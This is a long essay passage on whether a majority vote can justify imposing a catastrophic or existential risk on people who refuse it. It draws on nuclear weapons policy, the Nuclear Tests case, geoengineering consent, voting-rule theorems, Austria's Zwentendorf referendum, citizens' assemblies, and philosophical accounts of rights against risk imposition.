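The danger became permanent once several countries had the bomb, and voters had little say in it. Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that no decisions mattered more than those about nuclear weapons, and that hardly any had escaped democratic control so completely. Citizens had in effect handed these decisions to guardians, Plato's word for rulers qualified by superior knowledge. Dahl's main objection to this arrangement is that the hardest questions about nuclear weapons are moral. An engineer may know how accurate a missile is, but that does not make her an expert on whether to destroy a city in revenge for the destruction of another.

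Elaine Scarry's *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) is about the US president's power to launch nuclear weapons. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry also reads the right to bear arms as a way of distributing military force among the people. A government that needs a million soldiers has to persuade a million people to fight, and they can refuse, whereas a president who orders a nuclear launch needs very few people to cooperate. Defenders of the present system reply that a president might have only minutes to answer an attack, which is not enough time for Congress to meet. Scarry regards this as a reason to eliminate the weapons, because she thinks a self-governing people cannot have weapons that leave no time for consent.

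Both writers are concerned mainly with citizens of the armed state. If Congress debated and voted on every use of nuclear weapons, a farmer in Peru would have no more say than before, even though smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on every continent. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people might die after a war between the United States and Russia, most from hunger.

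More than half of humanity lives in countries without nuclear weapons, and many of their governments have objected to the risk that other countries' weapons impose on them. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose preamble describes the risks of these weapons as a concern for the security of all humanity. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations.

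Those nine reply that deterrence has prevented another world war, which benefits Peruvians too. This may be true, but nobody can test what would have happened over the past 80 years without the weapons. The argument from rivals is also at its strongest here, since a country that disarmed alone would leave eight others armed. That explains why no single country disarms, but it doesn't excuse the nine for failing to negotiate together. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about an extreme case in which a state's own survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote and left open whether one nation's survival could justify endangering everyone's.

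### France's tests in the Pacific

Countries have occasionally gone to court over a danger from abroad. In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in its Polynesian territories, a dispute that became the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974).

Australia complained that fallout from French nuclear tests was landing on its territory. It asked the International Court of Justice to declare that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific would break international law, and to order France not to carry them out. France argued that the amounts of fallout were negligible and harmed nobody's health, according to Quimbee's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*.

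Australia argued that spreading fallout over its land without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. This claim did not depend on winning the argument about health. New Zealand went further and claimed that every member of the international community had a right to be free of tests that cause fallout. If the Court had accepted this, a state could have objected to a shared danger on behalf of everyone.

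The International Court of Justice never decided whether France's atmospheric nuclear tests were lawful. France refused to appear, and when the Court told it in June 1973 to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand while the case was pending, it went on testing. In 1974, the French president and his ministers announced publicly that the atmospheric tests would end. The Court held that such announcements can legally bind a state, as Casebriefs' *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia & New Zealand v. France)* explains. By nine votes to six, it found that Australia's claim no longer had any object. After the ruling, France continued its tests underground.

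Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted in practice, but the court never answered their question of whether one state may expose another's people to a risk without permission. The court took 19 months to find that the dispute had disappeared. A delay like that would be worse with an existential risk, because the catastrophe might destroy the court before it ruled.

### What a government can sign away

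When Australia spoke of its consent, it meant its government's consent. In the 1950s that government had let Britain test atomic bombs in the Australian desert and on islands off the coast, though the people who were exposed had hardly given their permission. Prime Minister Robert Menzies agreed to the first test without consulting his cabinet. The fallout reached Aboriginal people living near the desert sites, and many Aboriginal Australians could not vote in national elections until 1962.

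Suppose the country in the 60 per cent case negotiates a treaty that all 193 members of the United Nations sign. This would be far better than a domestic vote, because governments could bargain for safety measures and a share of the benefits, and no state could claim that another had violated its rights.

The project also puts individual lives at risk, however. Peru's government can give up Peru's complaint about its airspace, but not the farmer's complaint about her life, which was never the government's to trade. If Peru is a democracy, its signature raises the same questions about outvoted minorities as the first country's vote did. If a government answers to nobody, its signature mainly reflects what its ruler wants. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Sweden that rates political systems, estimated that 72 per cent of people lived under autocracies in 2024.

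Counting governments also gives people in small states more weight than people in large ones. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. States with roughly 8 per cent of the world's population could in theory form a two-thirds majority there.

Treaties with undemocratic governments can still be valuable. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship when it agreed with the United States and Britain in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and children everywhere absorbed less radiation as a result. Nobody needed those children's consent to stop exposing them. A government can therefore do more for its people by refusing a danger than by accepting one. An unelected ruler's objection to the project protects the farmer whatever his motives, but his approval doesn't weaken her complaint. However, a ruler with a veto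 can also demand money for not using it.

### A world vote or a world assembly

In a global referendum, individuals would vote instead of states. Gould sees problems in letting the whole world vote on everything, but allows that a global vote might suit truly global questions such as climate change.

India's 2024 general election, the largest ever held, had about 970 million eligible voters and took six weeks. A vote of all 5.8 billion adults would be six times as large. A bigger difficulty than size is that governments would have to run the vote, including some that have never held an honest election. If such governments controlled the count for 20 per cent of the world's voters and all reported a unanimous yes, the project would pass with only 37.5 per cent support everywhere else. Discarding the suspect votes would exclude the people who already have the least say in how they are ruled.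 Even an honest count would not show that the majority was entitled to overrule the minority.

A world assembly has one clear advantage over a referendum, because its members could reject a proposal and ask for a safer one. Gould suggests that new democratic assemblies at the regional or global level may be necessary. In a small experiment in 2021, organizers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change before the UN conference in Glasgow. That assembly could only give advice, and nobody had authorized it to do more. In a similar assembly, about four of the 100 members would come from the country in the 60 per cent case.

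Bess admits that a vigorous, democratic United Nations seems like a distant dream to most people, though he thinks people in 2150 may take much of it for granted. This is a reason to build such institutions, but it does not help a government that wants to switch on its project next year unless that government is willing to wait.

### The debate over cooling the planet

Philosophers have discussed these problems most fully when writing about solar geoengineering. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, so dozens of countries could afford one. No one could opt out of the cooling, which might reduce heatwaves and also shift the rains that some farmers depend on. Few researchers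 expect it to threaten human survival.

The Oxford Principles, which a group of British academics drew up in 2009, call for researchers to notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, to obtain their prior informed consent. Wong (2015), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, asks what such consent could mean. He separates consent from public participation, since people can agree to a project they had no part in shaping, and compares three models: the explicit consent a patient gives, implied (or tacit) consent, and hypothetical consent.

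Wong notes that explicit consent is more demanding than it looks, because each person would apparently have to approve each decision. Approving of the institution that makes the decisions is not enough, since legitimate institutions can make illegitimate decisions. He thinks many writers on geoengineering have committed themselves to this model without argument because they already favour a political order in which citizens deliberate and take part directly. Since that ideal is debatable, he warns against assuming that explicit consent is the right standard for everyone.

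This is a fair criticism of a rule that would require a signature from every person on Earth. It has less force against the farmer's complaint, because she can object to being killed without believing in deliberative democracy or any other kind. The other two models fit her no better than they fit the people who voted no.

One approach Wong describes is to fit consent to its context. He cites Kyle Whyte, who argues that when research could affect indigenous peoples' basic needs and ways of life, the consent process should follow their own laws and customs and begin early. A dispute over consultation arose in Sweden in 2021, when Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon from Kiruna to test equipment for a later experiment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory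 committee recommended postponing the flight, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

Listening to the Saami worked because the researchers could cancel their test flight. If a full solar geoengineering programme were proposed, one people might refuse it by its own customs while another, facing deadly heat, accepted it by theirs. We could ask each people in the way its customs require, but the particles would drift over both, whatever each decided.

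Consent to geoengineering would also be hard to withdraw. If a programme had been masking a large amount of warming and then stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump within a decade or two. Partly for such reasons, Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues argued in 2013 that solar geoengineering is incompatible with democracy, because the technology would need central control for generations, whatever later voters wanted. Joshua Horton and colleagues replied in 2018 that this view of democracy is too narrow, since elected governments already make long commitments and delegate decisions to international bodies. Their reply shows that democracies could run a programme together, but it deals less well with withdrawal, because a country that left the international body would still live with the programme's effects on the climate.

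In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed that governments agree not to use solar geoengineering, because no existing institution could control it fairly and effectively. A country could cite the same lack of institutions as a reason to decide alone. Critics of the proposal answer that refusing to use the technology is also a decision made for everyone. A small number of rich countries caused much of the warming without asking the people it now endangers, and a ban might leave those people without protection.

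That answer is stronger for geoengineering than for the project in the 60 per cent case. People in a coastal village in Bangladesh are already in danger from other people's emissions, so they can demand to know why a foreign veto should keep them in danger. The farmer in Peru, by contrast, is not at risk from the project until another country decides to run it.

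## How the decision must be taken

Suppose the country in the 60 per cent case agrees to let everyone whom the project might kill take part in the decision. Somebody still has to settle how many yes votes are enough, what the ballot paper says and who may act on the result. These rules alone can decide the outcome. The project won its domestic vote under simple majority rule, but it would have lost with the same votes if the law had required two-thirds.

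### Why half is the usual threshold

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when people choose between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that satisfies four conditions:

1. It gives a result for every possible set of votes, although the result may be a tie.
2. It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
3. It treats the options alike, so if every voter changed sides, the result would change too.
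4. It responds to each vote, so if the options are tied and one person switches to yes, yes wins.

A two-thirds rule breaks the third condition. A proposal with 60 per cent in favour fails, and it would still fail if everyone switched sides.

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor reached the same rule in 1969 with a different argument. Rae imagined a person who has to choose a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up or what she will think of them. She wants the group's decision to match her own vote as often as possible. Suppose she sits on a committee of five, and each member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. Under majority rule, the decision matches her vote about 69 per cent of the time. If every proposal needs unanimous support, she can block anything she dislikes, but proposals she likes rarely pass, and the decision matches her vote only 53 per cent of the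 time.

Both theorems suit decisions in which being wrongly overruled is equally bad for either side. Rae's committee member minds losing equally whether they supported or opposed the proposal, and May's third condition would be hard to defend if one kind of mistake were much worse than the other. Constitutions sometimes reject this assumption. The US Senate needs a two-thirds vote to remove a president because the people who wrote the rule thought wrongly removing a president was a greater danger than wrongly keeping one.

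### When one side has more to lose

The threshold can take unequal losses into account. Let L be the loss to a person whom the project exposes against her will, and G the loss to a supporter who is denied the project. If a share *y* of the people vote yes, going ahead costs the others (1 − *y*) × L per head of population, and giving up the project costs the supporters *y* × G. Approval is worth its cost only when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when

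*y* > L / (L + G).

If the two losses are equal, the formula gives simple majority rule. Otherwise the required share rises quickly:

| Loss to an unwilling person (L) | Yes share must exceed |
|---|---|
| Equal to G | 50 per cent |
| 1.5 times G | 60 per cent |
| 3 times G | 75 per cent |
| 9 times G | 90 per cent |
| 99 times G | 99 per cent |

So a 60 per cent vote is enough only if exposing someone to the risk against her will is less than 1.5 times as bad as denying someone the project. That looks doubtful, because a disappointed supporter goes on with the life she already expected, while a refuser faces a 1 in 100 chance that her neighbours' project will kill her.

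A supporter can calculate the loss differently, though. If success would give everyone 30 more years, a refuser with 60 years left gives up 0.6 expected years and gains nearly 30. She then has no net loss, so any yes vote would justify the project. The threshold is high only if L includes something besides lost years, such as the wrong of being endangered without one's permission. People who take that wrong seriously will make L larger than people who count only expected benefits, and the formula cannot settle which of them is right.

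The result also depends on who is counted. If we treat everyone outside the country as exposed against their will, the yes share is about 2.5 per cent, and a supporter's loss would have to be 39 times a refuser's to justify the project. Suppose instead that the project were a defence against a comet with a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone, so that being denied it would be five times as dangerous as being exposed to it. The yes share required would then fall to one-sixth, and a small minority could authorize the project over everybody else's objections. Few people would accept that, which suggests that people want a vote to do more than add up losses.

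Refusers have another reason to be wary of the formula. Its threshold stays below 100 per cent however large L is, so, as under the collectivist principle, enough votes in favour can always outweigh one person's refusal.

### The price of requiring more agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a person would choose to minimize the sum of two kinds of cost. External costs are what she expects to lose when other people make decisions against her wishes. They fall as the required share of votes rises, and disappear at unanimity because she can block anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. They rise with the required share, steeply towards the end, because each of the last few holdouts can demand something in return for agreeing. The best share need not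 always be one half, and it will differ between decisions about street lighting and decisions about seizing people's homes.

Six astronauts deciding whether to try a dangerous repair could keep talking until they all agreed. Unanimity would suit them because their external costs would be high and their decision costs low. For the project, both costs are enormous. Outvoted people could lose everything, but 8.2 billion people could talk forever without agreeing, and some would die of diseases that the project might have cured. Buchanan and Tullock's method therefore supports requiring a share of the vote well above half but short of unanimity, though it doesn't give an exact figure.

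Rae objected that their external costs omit the costs imposed by people who block a decision. Brian Barry had illustrated the problem in 1965 with five people in a railway compartment that has no sign to say whether smoking is allowed. If smoking requires everyone's agreement, one non-smoker can prevent it, but if a ban requires everyone's agreement, one smoker can prevent the ban. A demanding rule protects whoever prefers what happens when the vote fails, so that default must be justified first. For the project, the default is doing nothing, and its best justification is that it leaves people with the dangers they already faced. Those dangers include the fatal illnesses that some supporters have, so this justification will not comfort them much.

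Melissa Schwartzberg makes a more general case against supermajority rules in *Counting the Many* (2014), arguing that they fail to respect voters' judgements equally. Under a 75 per cent rule, one no vote offsets three yes votes. She also denies that supermajority rules reliably protect vulnerable people, since any group that benefits from the existing arrangements can use the rules to block change. Southern senators in the United States spent decades obstructing civil rights laws with the filibuster, which let a minority prevent a vote. Schwartzberg would rather slow majorities down, through delays and further deliberation, than let minorities stop them. Sweden does something like this for constitutional amendments, which need two ordinary majority votes in parliament with a general election in between.

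Her first objection is strongest when a vote is purely a judgement about what is best for everyone. But a no voter in the 60 per cent case is also refusing to be put in danger, and a high threshold can give weight to that refusal without implying that the voter's judgement is better than anyone else's. Her second objection applies here more than one might expect, because the people who block the project could be mostly healthy and rich, while many of those who want to gamble are poor and ill.

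Whatever the threshold, it would be useful to require two successful votes several years apart. If a single win is enough and supporters can bring the project back every year, refusers have to defeat it every time. Suppose the project has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the required share in any given year, depending on the news and the weather. Over five annual votes, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. Requiring a second win years later would make it much rarer for a project to be approved by luck, without giving anyone's ballot extra weight.

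### Whether the majority is likely to be right

People sometimes defend a vote, or a large majority, as a safeguard against mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if 1,001 people judge independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Voting therefore magnifies the voters' competence or incompetence. Someone who thinks 55 and 45 per cent equally likely should give the majority's verdict no weight, since it is as likely to be wrong as right.

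The theorem has another consequence. If voters are independent and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the strength of the evidence depends on how many votes separate the sides, not on the winner's share. A lead of 20 votes favours the winning answer by about 55 to 1, whether 100 people voted or 100 million. This is implausible for a national referendum, because voters are not independent. If they all take their opinions from five broadcasters with equal audiences, and each broadcaster is right 55 per cent of the time, the vote contains only five independent judgements, and the majority is right about 59 per cent of the time.

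It is hard to tell whether 55 or 45 per cent is closer to the truth for an unprecedented risk. Psychologists have found that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, so they tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from diabetes. There are no past human extinctions to recall, so this habit would probably make the project seem safer than it is, unless films about the end of the world had the opposite effect.

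Feelings about a technology also affect how people judge it. In studies, people told that an unfamiliar technology has large benefits tend to conclude that its risks are small, though the two may be unrelated. A campaign that talked only about longer lives could therefore lower voters' estimate of the danger without saying anything false.

Careful thought corrects these errors less reliably once a question has become a mark of political identity. In an experiment published in 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people a table of results from an invented study and asked which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When the same kind of table was about gun control, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the correct answer suited the person's politics and very little if it did not. Many risks,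 such as those from food colourings, never become political, and even global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s. Voters might therefore judge the project best before the parties have taken sides on it.

Experts have the same problem, because they have never observed an extinction either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk is the risk if the calculation is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times her figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she made a mistake. The paper's test case is the safety estimates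 for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

The same reasoning applies to larger risks. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis behind the 1 in 100 figure is flawed, and the danger would be 1 in 5 in that case, the voters face a risk of nearly 3 in 100. The 60 per cent case favours the government because it assumes that the figure is right.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that democracies should respond to people's values but not to their blunders, and he would give much of the work of regulating risk to experts who compare costs and benefits. But a vote on the project mixes values and blunders. A woman may vote no because she thinks the danger is 1 in 10, or because she thinks 1 in 100 is too much. An expert can correct only her estimate of the danger. We want to know how people would vote if they believed the facts. Cost-benefit analysis is a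 poor way to find out because it usually prices a risk by the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, which is weak evidence of what they would accept for the whole human race. Asking people again after they have examined the evidence seems more promising.

Even perfectly informed voters would have to decide whether longer lives are worth a 1 in 100 chance of extinction. If that question has no correct answer independent of what people value, Condorcet's theorem does not apply to it.

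### Where a mandate gets lost

A public that wants the project can approve it in several ways. In a referendum, each voter decides directly. In a legislature, members with 51 per cent of the seats can pass the law, and if each won 51 per cent of the vote in their district, they may have been chosen by only about 26 per cent of voters. But legislators can question the engineers, add conditions and send the plan back for a safer design, which voters in a referendum cannot do. If legislators vote on this project knowing its 1 in 100 risk, at least some of the people the public elected have accepted that risk.

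Governments more often license dangerous technology by delegation. The legislature passes a general law that tells an agency to permit projects it considers acceptably safe. When a company later applies, the agency's experts decide that a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe is acceptable given the benefits. Although elected legislators created the agency and it followed the law, no elected person agreed to this risk. The risk has no mandate from voters because the legislature left the agency to decide how much danger is acceptable. A legislature could keep the mandate by writing a limit into the law, such as a ban on licensing any project with more than a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe. The agency could then check the engineering without deciding how much risk the public should accept.

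Christian Schütze, a journalist at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, described how such a procedure can look to local residents. His article is about a reactor site at Brokdorf in northern Germany, and German History in Documents and Images reprints it as *Constitutional Implications of the Campaign against Nuclear Power* (1976). More than 20,000 people had filed objections. The responsible minister explained that the state parliament did not have to take part because the executive handled such questions alone. The organizers of the hearings had local people and the experts they had invited speak on different days, and Schütze thought this let officials treat the residents as ignorant and the experts as outsiders. German courts have since said more about what parliament must decide for itself.

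Delegation has advantages, because an agency can inspect a cooling system, watch a project every day and withdraw its licence at once, which voters cannot do. A company that needs no licence has the weakest mandate, since a legislature does not approve something by failing to ban it. If no law covers a project, the people running it may even choose who judges its safety. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that this happened with particle accelerators, where those in charge of the facilities chose which scientists to consult. Those scientists applied their own ideas of an acceptable risk, which may not have matched the views of the public or of risk specialists.

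Most accounts of how people could authorize a risk add some conditions about the decision itself. Four of them come up repeatedly:

- The question is specific, so that a yes means yes to this project at this level of risk.
- The public gets to see the risk estimates, including how they might be wrong.
- People have a real option to refuse, which means that a no would actually stop the project.
- People can revoke their permission later.

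The 60 per cent case meets the first condition, and we have assumed that it meets most of the second. It meets the third for the electorate as a whole, but not for any single voter. Whether it meets the fourth depends on when the danger arises, because nobody can revoke permission for a catastrophe that has already happened.

### Austria's vote on a finished reactor

In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on a nuclear power station it had already built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. Nobody expected the reactor to end humanity, but everyone living nearby would have shared the danger, and the vote is a good test of the conditions above.

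For a long time almost nobody asked the public. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes how Austria's main parties and big economic associations agreed on nuclear power among themselves. In the early 1970s more than half the people in the region favoured the plant, and over 30 per cent were indifferent. In 1972 an opponent, Walter Soyka, came to the construction hearing with powers of attorney from more than 900 people, and the state police ended his protest by ordering him out of the room. When the government began an information campaign in 1976, almost nobody but opponents came to its events, and they used them to organize. By January 1978, when helicopters delivered the nuclear fuel, the country had a large protest movement.

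Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, had rejected a referendum but changed his mind when he could not get the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for a decision in parliament. Opponents could not have forced the vote. According to Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung*, an ordinary law goes to a referendum only if a majority in the lower house wants one, although a third of the members can demand one on a constitutional amendment.

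Voters were asked whether a law that parliament had just passed should take effect. The ballot question described it as a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, with a note in brackets that this meant starting up the Zwentendorf plant. Surf Wiki gives 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour, though other sources differ slightly. The no side won with 50.5 per cent, on a turnout of 64 per cent. If about 15,000 no voters had voted yes, the reactor would have started. In the small town of Pregarten, whose results Zeinhofer records in *Volksabstimmungen*, the no side won by 804 votes to 800.

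The question was fairly specific, since it named the plant. But it also asked about nuclear energy in general, so someone who supported nuclear power but distrusted this reactor could not express that view. The question included no estimate of the risk.

Some people were also voting about Kreisky. The House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978* says that he hinted he might resign if he lost, and that this made members of the People's Party especially active against the plant. The party had suddenly turned anti-nuclear. Thousands may have voted against Zwentendorf to get rid of the chancellor, and others may have voted for it to keep him. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE disputes that he decided the result, and cites a 1980 survey in which 52.5 per cent were still against the plant. The survey suggests that opposition did not depend on the threat to resign, but it doesn't show why the deciding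 15,000 voted as they did two years earlier.

Voters really could refuse the plant, which was remarkable because it was already finished. The conservation group Naturschutzbund says the government had counted on a clear yes. But Kreisky accepted the result, and in December parliament passed a law against nuclear power. Including maintenance and the eventual sale of its parts, the unused plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros. A poorer country might not have been able to afford to say no so late. Schütze had made a similar point about Brokdorf, where he expected the money already spent to influence any court or authority that later had to decide whether building should continue. If the vote had come before construction, a no would have cost less, and voters would have had less reason to feel that they were wasting something.

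The refusal was also easier to reverse than permission would have been. Bayer shows that the parties went on arguing about nuclear power for years after the referendum, although Forum Politische Bildung's *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (1998) calls the vote the surprising end of Austria's nuclear debate. Kreisky and the government after him both looked into starting the reactor, and they gave up only after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. If the vote had gone the other way by the same margin, opponents could also have kept campaigning, and a later majority could have shut the reactor down, but it could not have undone an accident that had happened in the meantime.

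The Swiss considered a much stricter rule around the same time. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, more than 120,000 people signed a proposal to require that a majority of all eligible voters in the region, not just of those who voted, approve any new nuclear plant. The government objected that this would distort the result, because abstentions and blank ballots would count as noes. They would indeed have counted that way, and at Austria's turnout a plant would have needed about 80 per cent of the valid votes. This is a distortion if the vote is only a way to choose between two policies, since people who stay at home should not affect that choice. But if the vote is meant to stand in for people's permission to endanger them, counting silence as refusal is consistent with what a doctor would do. Swiss voters narrowly rejected the proposal in 1979.

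Neither country gave a vote to people across the border, although Austrians had been in that position themselves. In the early 1970s, about 20,000 people in western Austria demonstrated against a reactor that Switzerland planned to build a few kilometres away at Rüthi.

### Letting citizens examine the risk first

The voters at Zwentendorf had only a few months of campaigning, much of it by people with other things at stake. A citizens' assembly is meant to improve on this by giving ordinary people, chosen by lottery, time to question experts and discuss the matter. *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance* defends this kind of deliberation as a way to reduce distorted perceptions of risk without handing the decision to experts.

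*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues for democratic decisions about existential risk in particular. Cremer and Kemp think a small and unrepresentative group of researchers, many of them funded by billionaires, has had too much influence over how people think about human extinction. They want deliberative assemblies to consider proposals for reducing such risks, and a wider pool of citizens, who will bear the risk, to approve the proposals before they go ahead. They give three reasons. First, humanity's future is a common project, so excluding people from decisions about it requires a compelling argument. Second, diverse groups make better judgements. Third, democracy works as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a danger that could kill them.

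Their second reason relies partly on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem-solvers will do better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little content and is of no use for understanding real groups. Even on a more charitable reading, it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. An assembly might be very good at finding a flaw in the reactor design or a safer version of the project, but the theorem gives us no reason to expect the assembly to be right about whether to gamble when its members want different things.

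The fail-safe argument has some evidence behind it. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines, that the public has little appetite for using nuclear weapons, and that people often become more concerned about a danger after deliberating on it. They also mention the complaint that citizens are too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which at least does not suggest recklessness. But voters can see a famine coming and punish a government for it, whereas after an existential catastrophe there will be no next election at which to punish anyone. The fail-safe has also failed in the 60 per cent case, where a majority knows the danger and accepts it because the benefits are so large. Cremer and Kemp do not say that the majority's approval would bind the others.

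The closest examples so far are citizens' assemblies on climate change, which could be catastrophic but doesn't usually involve accepting a new danger in return for a benefit. In France, 150 citizens chosen by lottery met in 2019 and 2020. Their proposals included making ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some immediately and parliament weakened others. No national citizens' assembly seems to have voted on whether to accept a stated chance of human extinction.

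Whoever organizes an assembly has a good deal of power over it, because they choose the question, the experts and the reading material. A government that wanted the project could choose all three to favor approval. boasblogs' *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy* even calls citizens' assemblies a form of "technocratic population management". One remedy is to give the project's opponents an equal part in selecting the witnesses. Another is to let the assembly change the question, so that it could ask for a version of the project with a 1 in 10,000 risk instead.

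An assembly of 100 people also has no mandate from the rest of the public, who did not elect it. This is a good reason to hold a wider vote afterwards, as Cremer and Kemp suggest. Ireland did this with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman discussed the issue for months before the 2018 referendum. If the country in the 60 per cent case copied Ireland, its voters would know more and could choose among better options, and some refusers might change their minds. Others would study the same evidence and still refuse.

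## Rights that limit what a majority may impose

Even after a well-run citizens' assembly and an honest referendum, someone who refused the risk can say that the voters had no right to gamble with her life. John Locke makes a similar claim about legislatures in the *Second Treatise*. He argues in section 23 that a man cannot agree to become a slave, because he has no power to destroy his own life and "nobody can give more power than he has himself". In section 135 he argues that a legislature has only the power that the members of society gave it, and since none of them had an arbitrary power to destroy their own lives or anyone else's, the legislature has no such power.

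Locke thought people may not destroy themselves because God made them and they belong to God. Many readers will reject that premise, but the refuser's objection does not depend on it. Suppose everyone has the right to gamble with her own life. If the 204 million yes voters pool their rights, they can gamble with 204 million lives, but neither they nor a larger majority can gamble with the refuser's life, because none of them has a right to do so.

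This argument depends on the view that a government has only the powers individuals give it. No individual may tax her neighbours or set a speed limit for them, yet parliaments do both, and Estlund thinks individuals did not give them that authority. He could accept Locke's rule about transferring power and still deny that it determines what a parliament may do.

Locke's limit also depends on the purpose of the risk. In section 139 he says that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but may not take a penny of the soldier's money, because only the order helps to preserve the community. By this test, a legislature could endanger its people to stop a comet but not to make them rich. Endangering them to lengthen their lives is a harder case because curing people also preserves them, so supporters of the project could cite Locke too.

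### Rights as trumps

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps. On his account, a person has a right when a collective goal is not a good enough reason to deny her something or to impose a loss on her. Such a right does not depend on where a government's authority comes from. Christiano's limits on majorities come from equality, so they may allow a danger that everyone shares. Dworkin's rights belong to each person separately, so the refuser can invoke hers even though the president would run the same risk.

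Dworkin allowed that a government might override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. But he thought that the most important rights do not give way merely to a major public benefit. The right not to be killed is surely one of these, so on this view greater wealth could not justify overriding it, no matter what share of the public voted for the wealth.

Courts enforce some rights against majorities, including the right to life. But the project put to the vote will probably kill nobody, so someone who refuses consent still has to show that she has a right not to be exposed to the risk, as well as a right not to be killed.

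### How a risk can violate a right

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that we still respond as we do when someone violates a right. The man's enjoyment, however great, could not justify what he did. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state may punish him.

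A supporter of the project might answer that risk is only a measure of our ignorance. The laws of physics may already determine whether the project is safe, and if it is safe, it endangers nobody. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry made a similar point about a toxin that sickens a quarter of the workers who breathe it. If only workers with a certain bodily trait fall ill, the toxin was never going to harm the others, although Perry thinks exposing them can still be wrong.

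Steigleder (2012) responds in *Risk and Rights* with another example involving a gun. A man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty. He still acted wrongly, because what he may do depends on what a reasonable person would have to assume beforehand. A country that runs the project while believing there is a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone also acts wrongly, even if the project turns out to have been safe.

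David McCarthy's Risk Thesis, which he defended in 1997, is the simplest explanation for these reactions. Under this thesis, we each have a right that other people not expose us to any risk of harm, however small. If only the yes voters have waived that right, the project infringes the rights of almost 8 billion people.

John Oberdiek looks for a deeper explanation in autonomy. He compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps around her, which leaves her fewer safe routes whether or not she knows about the traps. Steigleder objects that workers who dig up a pavement to repair cables also close off some of her routes, but do not violate her rights if they fence off the holes. He thinks the lost routes matter only because of the danger. The comparison with traps also fits the project badly, because success would give the refuser 30 more years in which to do things. If we counted only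 her options, the project might increase her autonomy.

Oberdiek also says that someone who imposes a risk claims an authority over another person's life that he does not have. This objection applies to the project even if the refuser's prospects improve. A surgeon who cures a patient by operating on her against her will has given her more options, but he has still made a decision that was hers to make.

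### Living at someone else's mercy

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think that complaints like this are about domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's power to interfere with you at will and with impunity. On this view, an enslaved man with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time.

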